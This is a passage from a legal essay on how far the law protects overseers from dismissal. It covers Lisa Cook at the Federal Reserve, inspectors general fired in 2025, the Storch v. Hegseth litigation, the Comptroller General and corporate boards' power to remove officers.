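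A long statutory tradition is not enough to protect other officials. FTC commissioners had 91 years of Supreme Court precedent behind them and still lost. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the justices may look for counterparts from the founding era when they consider other protections. A government auditor who needed such a counterpart would probably cite the Comptroller of the Treasury, but that office is a weak precedent for removal protection because no statute limited the Comptroller's removal.

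### The second attempt to remove Cook

The majority read the district judge's order as blocking only the August 2025 dismissal letter. Under that reading, Trump could try again after giving Cook notice and a chance to reply. Barrett found this reading implausible because the order barred Cook's removal on "the grounds stated" in that letter, and the stated ground was mortgage fraud.

The administration tried again in early August 2026, when the White House asked Cook to respond to the allegations, as Axios' *Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports. Her lawyers answered on 26 August that any error was "an entirely inadvertent oversight". As evidence, they said that she had first used the lender's website to ask about a vacation-home mortgage, and that other documents described the property as a second home.

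In October Trump created a "committee of inquiry" to examine the allegations. Roberts had mentioned an earlier committee of inquiry, which President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials, as an example of more formality than the law requires. Rugaber (2026), in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, reported that the new panel would question Cook on 5 November in a closed hearing at the White House and publish a transcript. Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for Labor Secretary.

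Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said she could not attend a hearing before the Federal Reserve's December meeting (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). The administration moved the hearing to 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). On 17 November her lawyers announced that she would not take part. They described the committee as a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Officials had already told her that the committee might draw adverse inferences from her absence. Prosecutors have not charged her with anything.

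Cook has stayed in office for more than fifteen months since Trump first tried to dismiss her. Her right to notice and a reply gave her time and forced the administration to build its case in public. But the people hearing that case work for Trump, who wants her gone, and Roberts's opinion does not clearly forbid that. If Trump dismisses her again, her job will depend on how judges apply the test for "cause," which Roberts only outlined.

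### Inferior officers

The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm senior officials, but it allows Congress to let the President, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers without a Senate vote. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court inferred from this power over appointment that Congress also has power over removal.

The Navy discharged a cadet engineer named Perkins to save money, although a statute allowed it to dismiss him only if he failed an examination or a court-martial found him guilty of misconduct. The Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict removal "as it deems best for the public interest". Because this reasoning depends on who makes the appointment, it does not readily cover officials whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, such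 as inspectors general at the largest agencies.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is much more relevant to overseers than the cadet engineer's case, because it concerned a prosecutor whose job was to investigate senior members of the executive branch. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him over the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Congress responded in 1978 with a law creating what were later called independent counsels. If the Attorney General found enough evidence against a senior official, he asked a panel of three judges to appoint a counsel. Only the Attorney General could remove the counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity. He had to report his reasons to the judges and to Congress, and the counsel could ask a court for reinstatement.

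Alexia Morrison was the independent counsel investigating whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had misled Congress. Olson refused to comply with a subpoena and argued that her office was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the law creating the office by seven votes to one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist classed her as an inferior officer because the Attorney General could remove her, her powers covered only certain crimes and people, and her job ended with the investigation. He also thought that requiring good cause for her removal did not impede the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty, since the Attorney General could still dismiss a counsel who misbehaved.

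Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, argued that prosecution is executive power and that the Constitution gives all of that power to the President. Much of Roberts's reasoning in *Slaughter* is similar. But Scalia accepted *Perkins*. He objected that Morrison was nobody's subordinate, because the Attorney General could not tell her whom to investigate or charge. Scalia wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Edmond v. United States* (1997), which moved towards his view and described inferior officers as people whose work a senior appointee directs and supervises. Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's long investigation of President Bill Clinton had turned many members of both parties against it.

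Congress can probably protect an overseer's job if she is an inferior officer who takes instructions from a superior, but that superior can narrow her inquiry, reassign it or hold back her report. If no one can direct her, she starts to look like a principal officer, and after *Slaughter* Congress cannot protect a principal officer who exercises executive power. The independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* had both a protected job and freedom from direction. That decision still stands, but today's Court probably would not extend it to a new office.

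### Comans and Comey

The first ruling after *Slaughter* on whether *Perkins* survives came in July 2026, in the case of Mary Comans, former chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief. She supervised about 450 employees and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion until the administration dismissed her in February 2025. A civil service statute allowed her removal only on grounds such as misconduct or neglect of duty. The administration said it needed no such grounds because it was acting under Article II of the Constitution.

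Judge Michael Nachmanoff disagreed, as *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) explains. He used Rehnquist's test from *Morrison*, asked whether the restriction impeded the President's ability to do his duty, and answered with "a clear 'no.'" He doubted that Comans was an officer, since much of her work was managerial or advisory, but thought Congress could protect her whether she was an inferior officer or an ordinary employee.

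Baker and colleagues think she was probably an inferior officer, though only just. The deciding factor was a set of regulations that let FEMA's chief financial officer approve certain costs of managing disasters, not her rank, staff or budget. They note that if the Supreme Court ever overrules *Perkins*, one official could be protected and another with the same title not, because their agencies have given them different powers. An auditor who only reports might then be better protected than one who can also freeze a payment.

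In New York, Judge Jesse Furman reached a similar result for a federal prosecutor in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026). Maurene Comey had served for nearly ten years and had excellent appraisals. On 16 July 2025 she received an email dismissing her under Article II, without notice or a chance to respond. She alleged that she was fired because of her father, James Comey, the former FBI director and longtime opponent of Trump. By statute, the Justice Department could remove her only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and an opportunity to be heard.

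Furman ruled for her on 26 October 2026. He held that the dismissal violated the civil service statute and that nearly two centuries of precedent let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers. He added that a district judge has no authority to declare Supreme Court precedents no longer binding, and that the administration's argument was wrong in any case.

Comey did not return to work as a prosecutor. Furman inferred that she had taken another job on 20 December 2025, so he ordered back pay and reinstatement on paper up to that date. She won almost all the relief she could still use, but it took fifteen months, and by then the Justice Department had long since achieved what she said was its aim.

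### The government's case against Perkins

The administration reads *Slaughter* to mean that the President must be able to remove anyone who exercises executive power, whatever their rank, and argues that Comans and Comey fit none of the exceptions the justices left open. It treats *Perkins* as a narrow decision about minor officials, citing *Seila Law*, which described the exception as covering inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". It goes further for prosecutors, arguing that they use powers that belong to the President alone and that Congress may not regulate at all.

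This argument has some force. Roberts reasoned that the President controls his subordinates only if he can remove them at will, and if that is true of an FTC commissioner, it is not obvious why it wouldn't be true of a prosecutor. Baker and colleagues give the usual answer, which is that the President can also control an inferior officer through her superior, who can override her decisions and whom the President can dismiss. He therefore doesn't need to dismiss the inferior officer to stop her from using his power against his wishes.

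*Slaughter* may even have strengthened this answer. In the 2010 case on the accounting oversight board, the justices objected to two layers of protection from removal. Now that the President can remove most agency heads at will, an inferior officer's protection is usually the only layer.

The answer works less well for an overseer, because a superior who can reverse a decision to approve a grant still can't make a true finding false. If an investigator discovers that the head of her agency has lied, the head can control her only by stopping the inquiry or suppressing the report, which is what an overseer's protection should prevent. A President could argue that such an investigator escapes the supervision on which *Perkins* now seems to depend. The investigator's best reply is that her report binds nobody, so she has little executive power for the President to control.

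### An employment tribunal that the President controls

Federal employees must normally appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) before they can go to court. Congress designed the board to be independent, but an appeals court held that the President can remove its members at will. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling the day after it decided *Slaughter*.

The MSPB's two remaining members have since accepted the administration's theory of Article II. In the cases of Jackler and Jaroch, they held that they had no jurisdiction over the removal of an employee whom the agency can characterise as an inferior officer. An agency could then defeat an employee's claim by making her job sound more important. The issue affects far more than two people, because the cases went to the full bench of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that normally reviews the MSPB's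 decisions.

Comans was able to take her case to court instead of the MSPB because the administration had defended her dismissal as a removal under Article II. It told the MSPB that such a removal fell outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, but when she sued, it told Nachmanoff that she should have stayed at the MSPB. He ruled that Congress had assigned the MSPB only removals under the civil service statute, so her case belonged in court. An agency could try to keep similar cases at the MSPB by citing the statute as well as Article II in its dismissal letters.

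An association of immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, challenged a policy on what they may say in public. A federal appeals court questioned whether employees must still use the tribunal if it no longer works as Congress intended, and ordered a lower court to determine whether it does. On 26 May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that order because neither side had raised the point. Thomas, joined by Barrett, wrote that the theory was also wrong because a President does not change the statute by removing officials. A dismissed official with a valid legal protection may therefore have to ask people whom the President can remove at will to enforce it.

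### The Comptroller General

The third way to protect an overseer is to put her outside the executive branch. Congress did this in 1921, when it created the Comptroller General to lead what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO audits federal spending, investigates how agencies run their programmes, and reports to Congress.

The President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders recommend a list of candidates. She serves a single fifteen-year term, so she has no need to please anyone to win reappointment. The President cannot dismiss her, but Congress can remove her by impeachment or, after notice and a hearing, by a joint resolution on listed grounds such as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A joint resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Congress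 has never removed a Comptroller General.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) shows a drawback of this independence. A 1985 law set falling limits on the federal deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit was going to exceed them. Two budget offices, one working for the President and one for Congress, estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts for each programme. The Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, reviewed their figures and reported his own conclusions to the President, who had to order exactly the cuts Bowsher specified.

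The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned in three steps:

1. An officer whom only Congress can remove is subservient to Congress.
2. Bowsher was executing the law, because he had to interpret it, judge the facts and tell the President what to cut.
3. Congress may not control the execution of the laws except by passing new ones, so it may not give that work to an officer whom it can remove.

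Justice Byron White thought the first step was unrealistic. He saw no practical threat to Bowsher's independence, because Congress had never used its removal power and normally could not use it without the President. Justice Harry Blackmun would have struck down the old removal provision and saved the budget law. Burger's majority instead let the Comptroller General keep his protection but took away his power to determine the cuts. In 1987 Congress gave that task to the President's budget office.

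This is a smaller loss for an auditor than for a regulator. Congress may gather information about the executive branch and employ people to do it. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court had already distinguished investigative powers, which Congress could give to its own committees, from the power to enforce the law. The GAO can therefore tell Congress and the public that an agency has wasted money or broken the law without any risk that the President will dismiss its head, but it depends on someone else to act on the report.

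Working outside the executive branch also makes it harder to get evidence. An auditor inside an agency can ask colleagues for a file, and her superiors can order them to hand it over. In 2002 David Walker, who headed the GAO as Comptroller General, sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records about the people his energy task force had met. A federal judge dismissed the case because Walker had not suffered the kind of injury that would entitle him to sue, and the GAO did not appeal.

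## Inspectors general and the duty to give notice and reasons

An inspector general has the inside access that the Comptroller General lacks, and she can usually open an audit even if the agency head objects. But Congress has never limited the grounds on which the President may remove the inspectors general he appoints. It only requires him to give Congress his reasons in writing 30 days beforehand, which slows the removal and makes it public.

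The federal government has 70 inspectors general created by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The President appoints 35 of them with the Senate's consent, including those at every cabinet department. Agency heads appoint and can remove the other 35, most of whom work at smaller bodies such as the National Science Foundation. The 30-day notice rule covers 63 of the 70.

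The duty to give notice leaves it to Congress to respond to a dismissal. Members have a month to find out what the inspector general was investigating, and written reasons give them a claim to check. If they suspect that the President is hiding something, they can call her to testify, delay a nominee or threaten to cut a budget. If Congress does nothing, the dismissal takes effect on schedule.

### From reasons to detailed reasons

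Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, partly to restore public trust after Watergate. Its investigators had also found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose own audit and investigative units were weak. The Senate committee behind the act saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in letting officials control the audits of their own programmes. The act created twelve inspectors general. The President could remove them and had to tell both houses of Congress his reasons, but not in advance. Ronald Reagan dismissed 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general soon after his inauguration in 1981.

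Congress next changed the law in 2008, after a debate over stronger protection. Some reformers wanted to allow removal only for cause, to stop Presidents from dismissing inspectors general for political reasons. At congressional hearings in 2007, opponents objected that this would also protect those who did the job badly. Congress instead required the President to send it his reasons at least 30 days before the removal. Lawmakers could now object while the inspector general was still in office, but the law did not specify how detailed the reasons had to be.

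President Trump exposed that gap in 2020. On 3 April he dismissed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. It was the first of two removals within four days, according to *How to Legally—and Illegally—Fire Inspectors General* (Butash, 2020). In May he dismissed the State Department's inspector general, the fourth to go in six weeks, and wrote to congressional leaders that he had lost confidence in him. Lawfare reported at the time that, according to Democrats, the inspector general appeared to be investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who had asked for the dismissal.

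Nobody can check a reason like "loss of confidence", so in 2022 Congress amended the act to require a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal. The President must also tell Congress about any open or completed inquiry into the inspector general, which should help it distinguish a real misconduct case from a pretext. The amendments also limit when the President can put an inspector general on leave and whom he can choose as a temporary replacement. President Joe Biden removed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board under the new rules in 2024.

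These provisions were still in force in August 2026. They specify how much the President must explain, but not which reasons are acceptable. He would apparently comply by writing a long, specific letter saying that an inspector general's audits had embarrassed his administration.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, four days after his second inauguration, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. The next day, Reason (2025) collected press counts of 12, 15 and 17, and the Congressional Research Service now puts the number at 18. Trump had appointed many of them in his first term. Cornett (2025) notes in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* that Justice and Homeland Security were the only cabinet departments to keep their inspectors general.

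The White House personnel office dismissed the inspectors general, effective immediately, in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut them off from their devices, computer networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Christi Grimm, one of those dismissed, had led an office of more than 1,600 people at the Department of Health and Human Services.

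Trump had given Congress no notice. He told reporters that he didn't know those he had dismissed, but that some people thought they were unfair or not doing their jobs. Hannibal Ware, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, also chaired the council that coordinates inspectors general across the government. He replied to the personnel office that its emails were not legally sufficient to remove anyone.

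Congress reacted mildly to the dismissals, though it could have imposed political consequences on the President. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican with a long record of defending inspectors general, said there might be good reason for the dismissals and that he would like to hear it. He also noted that Congress had not received the 30-day notice the law requires. Senators wrote to ask for the notice and the reasons, but had received no answer by late September, CBS News reported. By then the Senate had begun confirming replacements.

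Earlier Presidents, and Trump in his first term, had complied with the version of the rule then in force. That suggests the rule had some force, since a President who sends Congress even a one-line letter about lost confidence acknowledges a duty to it. The rule seems to have worked, much as *Humphrey's Executor* did, mainly because Presidents chose to follow it. In 2025 Trump did not follow it, and the inspectors general had to ask a court to enforce it.

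### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February 2025. They came from the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and from the Small Business Administration. They argued that they still held their offices because dismissals without notice or case-specific reasons had no legal effect. They asked for back pay and an order letting them return to work.

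Two days after filing the case, the inspectors general asked for emergency reinstatement, and Judge Ana Reyes held a ten-minute hearing, approximately. She rebuked their lawyers for treating the matter as an emergency and threatened sanctions if they did not withdraw the request, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*. In March she asked what good reinstatement would do if the inspectors general might serve only 30 more days, all of them on leave. She also said she was not comfortable letting the President break the law without consequence.

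The administration's lawyers replied that the president could remove inspectors general "without any showing of cause" and did not have to wait 30 days, TribLive reported. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported them in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*. He argued that removal at will is "the overwhelming default rule" and that none of the exceptions covered his former colleagues. A group of senators filed a brief for the other side.

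On 24 September 2025, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, because he had given Congress neither notice nor reasons. But a court will normally grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, only to someone who faces irreparable harm, which money could not make good later. In her view, the inspectors general had not shown such harm. The President could lawfully dismiss them on 30 days' notice, so his violation had deprived them of 30 days of work. If she reinstated them, he could write to Congress and remove them again a month later. She called the failure to give notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (quoted in Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025).

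This reasoning would defeat almost any protection that only delays removal. A court measures the overseer's loss by comparing what happened with what would have happened if her principal had followed the rules. If the rules guarantee her less, she loses less when her principal breaks them, and her claim to get the job back is weaker. Lisa Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve during her lawsuit partly because her statute also requires cause for removal, so proper notice and a hearing might have ended with her keeping her post.

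Reyes's comparison assumes that notice would have changed nothing. Trump would have had to write separate, detailed explanations for some 17 people he said he did not know. He might have found that difficult and, in some cases, given up, but the plaintiffs could not prove that he would have. The notice was also owed to Congress, which did not sue, rather than to the plaintiffs.

She did not decide whether the notice requirement was itself unconstitutional, as the administration argued, though she thought the precedents limiting removal were on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice", as quoted in Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She also put off the claim for back pay and paused the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*.

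The case resumed after that decision. The two sides filed a joint report on 13 July 2026, and a week later Reyes told them to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling on the law without a trial. She set early August for their opening requests and the week of 24 August for a conference. As of late July, she had not ruled on compensation. The inspectors general may be owed about a month's pay if the violation deprived them only of a notice period, or salary for as long as they remained lawfully in office if the dismissals had no legal effect.

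### Is a duty to explain a restriction on removal?

Three days after the dismissals, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who once ran the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, argued that they were probably lawful. In *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, Goldsmith (2025) accepts that Trump defied the 2022 act but thinks its notice provision is probably unconstitutional.

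Goldsmith reads the notice-and-reasons provision as a very weak for-cause rule, since the President must have some substantive reason and must state it before he acts. He then asks whether the exception for inferior officers could save it. Inspectors general are probably inferior officers, because they work under the general supervision of the agency head. But Goldsmith doubts that their duties are as limited, or as free of policymaking, as *Seila Law* seemed to require. Unlike the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson*, they cannot prosecute, but they serve with no fixed end date, can examine anything their agency does, and set policy for its audits.

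The first step of this argument is the most doubtful, because the notice rule, unlike a for-cause rule, does not forbid any dismissals. Goldsmith allows that "changing priorities" might count as a substantive rationale. If so, a President who is candid about his reasons can dismiss any inspector general, and the rule only delays the dismissal.

The 30-day wait could still matter constitutionally, because an inspector general whom the President no longer trusts keeps her subpoena power and access to files during that time. A judge who reads *Slaughter* literally might find that too long. The same judge would have more trouble striking down the 1978 version, which let the President remove an inspector general immediately and explain the decision to Congress afterwards, because a later explanation probably would not interfere with the removal. The Congressional Research Service considers *Slaughter*'s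 effect on Congress's options here unclear.

### Limits on who takes over

Goldsmith thought the notice rule was relatively unimportant because the President could easily satisfy it. He thought it mattered much more who replaced the people Trump had dismissed.

Under the 2022 amendments, when an inspector general's post falls vacant, a senior official from the same office fills it temporarily. The President can choose someone else, but only another Senate-confirmed inspector general or a senior employee who has worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days in the preceding year, and must give Congress 30 days' notice of the change. The President therefore can't dismiss an inspector general and immediately install a political aide as the temporary successor.

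Goldsmith expected these limits on temporary appointments to survive in court even if the notice rule did not. The President's power to remove officials follows from his power to appoint them under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. His power to name temporary officials comes instead from his duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and the Justice Department has long accepted that Congress can regulate it. Attorneys General treated an 1868 statute on vacancies as the only lawful way to fill the posts it covered. Goldsmith worried most about the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity, which seemed to make part of the take-care duty exclusive to the President, though he doubted that the decision applied to temporary appointments.

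His prediction about the law still seems sound, but the limits did less in practice than he hoped. By September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices with other people from the inspector general community, as the law allows. One of those replaced was René Rocque at the Department of Education, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling her office's inquiry into staff cuts. The amendments limited who could succeed Rocque but did not protect her from being replaced.

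They also apply only until the Senate confirms someone. The Senate had confirmed at least two new inspectors general by September 2025, though Goldsmith had thought it probably would not confirm any that year. One was Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs, who had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she would audit. Democrats objected to that connection.

Many inspector general posts have stayed vacant, and observers disagree about how much this matters. An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who could give it to her. But in a Government Accountability Office survey, some inspectors general and their staff said that acting heads are usually career officials with the same legal powers and commitment to independence as permanent ones. Both points can be true, because an acting head who doesn't want the permanent job has less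 to lose by annoying those people.

Inspectors general can also face pressure without being dismissed. Political appointees now hold management jobs inside some of their offices, which is a sharp break with past practice. In the autumn of 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's coordinating council for more than a month, which took down a public website of their reports and several online forms for reporting fraud. One early analysis found that some offices published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, while the administration was cutting staff across the executive branch.

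### Could Congress require cause?

A for-cause rule would have answered Reyes's objection, because the President could not have dismissed the inspectors general again after 30 days without cause. Whether Congress can still enact such a rule depends first on whether inspectors general exercise executive power. The best argument that they do not relies on the passage in *Slaughter*, drawn from *Buckley v. Valeo*, that distinguishes enforcement from the investigative powers Congress could give its own committees.

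Most of an inspector general's work fits that description. An audit compares what an agency does with what the law or its own policy requires, and ends with recommendations that the agency can reject. Twice a year, the inspector general sends a report to the agency head, who may add comments but must pass it to Congress unaltered. A congressional committee with enough staff could do all of this, and committees can issue subpoenas too.

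An inspector general's office may also have powers that no congressional committee could have. A 2002 law authorized some of these offices to carry firearms, make arrests without a warrant, and seek and carry out search warrants. Their investigations can lead to indictments, although prosecutors decide whether to bring them. In *Slaughter* the justices treated each of the FTC's enforcement powers as executive, and a court would probably see an arrest the same way. The administration could add that an inspector general does more than assist Congress, because she also serves the agency head, who supervises her and whom she must keep informed.

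Congress could try to fix this by protecting an auditor who only examines and reports, and moving the armed investigators to an office that the President controls. But when the auditor's staff found signs of a crime, they would have to hand the evidence to people whom the President could dismiss and who might do nothing with it.

The other possible basis is *United States v. Perkins*, which could cover inspectors general appointed by agency heads but probably not those appointed by the President. Congress could change that by letting each cabinet secretary appoint the department's inspector general and forbidding dismissal without cause.

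This plan would make the appointment less independent, because the secretary would choose the person who investigates the secretary. Gary Kepplinger, then general counsel of the Government Accountability Office, argued in 2009 that an auditor is more independent the further her appointment is from the body she audits. A for-cause rule would then make it hard to remove a compliant appointee. The 2007 objection about inspectors general who do the job badly would also apply. A separate committee of inspectors general and other officials already examines misconduct allegations against inspectors general, and Congress could make its findings part of the removal process, but those findings would not address poor work that falls short of misconduct.

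### Inspectors general who answer to a board

Some inspectors general already have stronger protection because they work for agencies run by boards or commissions. The rules vary considerably:

| Where the inspector general works | Who can remove her | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and large agencies | The President | 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons |
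| Smaller agencies with a single head | The agency head | The same notice and reasons |
| Smaller agencies run by a board or commission | The board or commission | Written agreement of two-thirds of its members, plus notice and reasons |
| Postal Service | Its governors, jointly with members of the Postal Regulatory Commission | Cause, and written agreement of seven of the nine governors and three commissioners |
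| Capitol Police | The Capitol Police Board | A unanimous vote of its voting members, and written reasons to Congress |

A two-thirds rule makes dismissal a group decision, and members who favor it may have to persuade those who object. How much the rule adds to a simple majority requirement depends on the size of the board. On a five-member commission, two-thirds means four votes, one more than a bare majority. On a three-member board, it means two votes, which is the same as a bare majority. The written agreement then matters more than the fraction, because each member who supports the dismissal has to sign.

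Vacancies can weaken the protection further. If the law counts only the members in office, two remaining commissioners can dismiss an inspector general if both agree, and a sole remaining commissioner can do it alone. The Postal Service's rule requires the agreement of seven governors regardless of vacancies, so empty seats make dismissal harder. With fewer than seven governors in office, nobody could remove the inspector general, even for serious misconduct.

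The Postal Service is also the one body in the table whose inspector general can be removed only for cause, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. She serves a renewable seven-year term. Since 2022 she has also audited the Postal Regulatory Commission, which is presumably why her removal requires the agreement of some of its members as well as that of the Postal Service.

All of these rules relied on board members who could disagree with the President and keep their jobs. After *Slaughter*, he can dismiss the members of most such commissions at will. If a commission refused to remove its inspector general, he could dismiss the members who voted no and either replace them, if the Senate confirmed his choices, or leave their seats empty until those who favoured removal made up two-thirds of the remaining members. The two-thirds rule still protects inspectors general from the boards they audit,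 as Congress intended, but it gives them much less protection from a President who controls the board.

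## The board's power to dismiss officers in corporate law

A company's directors usually have more freedom to dismiss an overseer than the federal boards that need a two-thirds majority to remove their inspectors general. In most companies the board can dismiss any officer, but there are exceptions, which lawyers often leave out. *Hiring & Firing Officers In California* (2016) quotes one commentator as saying that the board "always has that authority", but notes that in California it depends on the company's articles and bylaws. Some other states let a company give the power to someone else, and in New York the directors sometimes lack it altogether. A head of audit may not be an officer, in which case the chief executive can probably dismiss her without asking the directors.

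### Four statutes on officers

The law of the state where a company incorporates governs its internal affairs, wherever it has its offices. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so an AI company based in San Francisco probably follows Delaware's rules on officers rather than California's. Many other states use the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that an American Bar Association committee writes for legislatures. Thirty-three jurisdictions have adopted all or substantially all of it, according to the association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020).

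| Law | Who can dismiss an officer | Can a company change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, sections 141(a) and 142 | The board, though the statute only implies it | Yes, in the charter |
| Model Act, section 8.43 (Massachusetts version) | The board, at any time, with or without cause | The section makes no exception |
| New York, section 716 | The board, with or without cause, unless the shareholders elected the officer | Partly: the charter can have shareholders elect an officer, and then only they can dismiss her |
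| California, section 312 | The board, at its pleasure | Yes, in the charter (called the articles) or the bylaws |

Delaware's statute is the least explicit. Section 142 lets the bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. Each officer stays until a successor takes over or until her "earlier resignation or removal", but the section does not specify who may remove her. The board's power to do so comes from the more general section 141(a) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), under which the board manages the company's business, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Gorman v. Salamone*, confirms that a charter can expressly reserve the removal of officers for the stockholders. The board therefore holds this power by default, though a company needs a charter amendment to change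 that.

The Model Act's rule looks mandatory. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8.43* lets the board remove "any officer at any time with or without cause", with no exception for a charter or bylaw that provides otherwise. Under the companion section, 8.44, as it appears in Vermont Statutes Online's *Contract rights of officers*, appointment does not by itself give an officer contract rights, and removal does not take away any she has. States also add their own variations, such as one in PocketLaw's *Contract Rights of Officers* that lets an officer dismiss anyone he appointed to office, unless the charter, the bylaws or the board provide otherwise.

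California's rule is the easiest to change. Under *Corporations Code section 312* (Public.Law), officers serve at the board's pleasure "except as otherwise provided by the articles or bylaws", and subject to any rights under an employment contract. A board can often give up its power over officers and later take it back, because it can amend the bylaws alone.

New York is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a board can always dismiss an officer. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 715*, a charter may have the shareholders elect some or all officers. Under section 716, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Removal of officers*, the board cannot dismiss an officer whom the shareholders elected, even for misconduct. It can only suspend her authority, and only for cause. A suspension would still stop a shareholder-elected head of audit from working, and the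 shareholders could dismiss her without cause. Her term would also end at the next annual shareholders' meeting unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

Section 716 also provides a remedy for the opposite problem, when the board protects an officer who should be removed. The state attorney general, or shareholders with ten per cent of the votes, can ask a court to remove the officer for cause. Courts almost never do so. The blog NY Business Divorce counted fewer than a dozen appeals court decisions in two decades that even cited this section or its counterpart for directors, and none of them removed anyone on the merits.

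None of the four statutes requires a board to give an officer notice, reasons or a hearing. An inspector general at least has a statutory right to have Congress told why she is being removed, but a head of audit has no similar protection unless her company or a regulator provides it.

### A bylaw that let stockholders dismiss officers

John Gorman controlled a majority of the votes at Westech Capital, a financial company, and sat on its board. In July 2014 he used those votes to amend the bylaws so that stockholders could dismiss officers. He immediately dismissed the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and elected himself to the job. Salamone refused to recognise these changes and continued to act as chief executive.

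Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, held the new bylaw invalid in *Gorman v. Salamone* (Noble, 2015). Stockholders may use bylaws to regulate how a board makes decisions, but not to make business decisions for it. Gorman argued that his bylaw was procedural because it only settled who selects and replaces officers. The judge, Noble, thought that dismissing an officer was plainly a business decision, and doubted that a board could set long-term strategy if it could not control who served as chief executive. He also foresaw an endless loop in which the stockholders and the board kept replacing each other's chosen officers.

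These reasons fit a chief executive better than a head of audit, who does not carry out the company's strategy. The directors can rely on the head of audit's reports partly because the people who carry out that strategy don't control her. But Noble's ruling covers corporate officers in general, and section 141(a) has no exception for auditors.

In a footnote, he left some room for procedural protection, writing that a bylaw that merely prescribed a method for the board to remove officers "would perhaps be permissible". A bylaw requiring the directors to hear the head of audit before voting on her dismissal might therefore survive. One that allowed her dismissal only for misconduct would be more vulnerable, because it would limit what the directors may decide and not just how they decide it.

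Gorman also tried to have the board dismiss Salamone. He and another director, Terrence Ford, made the motion on a conference call in February 2015. Salamone and two allies voted to adjourn before the motion came to a vote, so Gorman and Ford reconvened on another line and passed it themselves. Directors can dismiss an officer only by acting as a board, and Noble held that this vote had no effect because the board had at least four members and two were not a majority.

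Noble suggested that someone in Gorman's position could lawfully replace the directors. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove directors with or without cause, although they usually need cause to remove directors who serve staggered terms. The new directors can then dismiss the officer. A controlling stockholder therefore needs two steps to dismiss an officer, while the President needs only one, but the stockholder may well get the same result.

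### The treasurer of the New York Giants

Francis McQuade, treasurer of the company that owned the New York Giants baseball team, lost his job for doing something close to an auditor's work. In 1919 Charles Stoneham acquired a majority of the company's shares. He sold 70 shares each to McQuade, who paid just over $50,000, and to John McGraw, the team's manager. The three agreed to use their "best endeavors" to keep one another in office as directors and as president, treasurer and vice-president. They also agreed not to change salaries or company policy unless all three consented.

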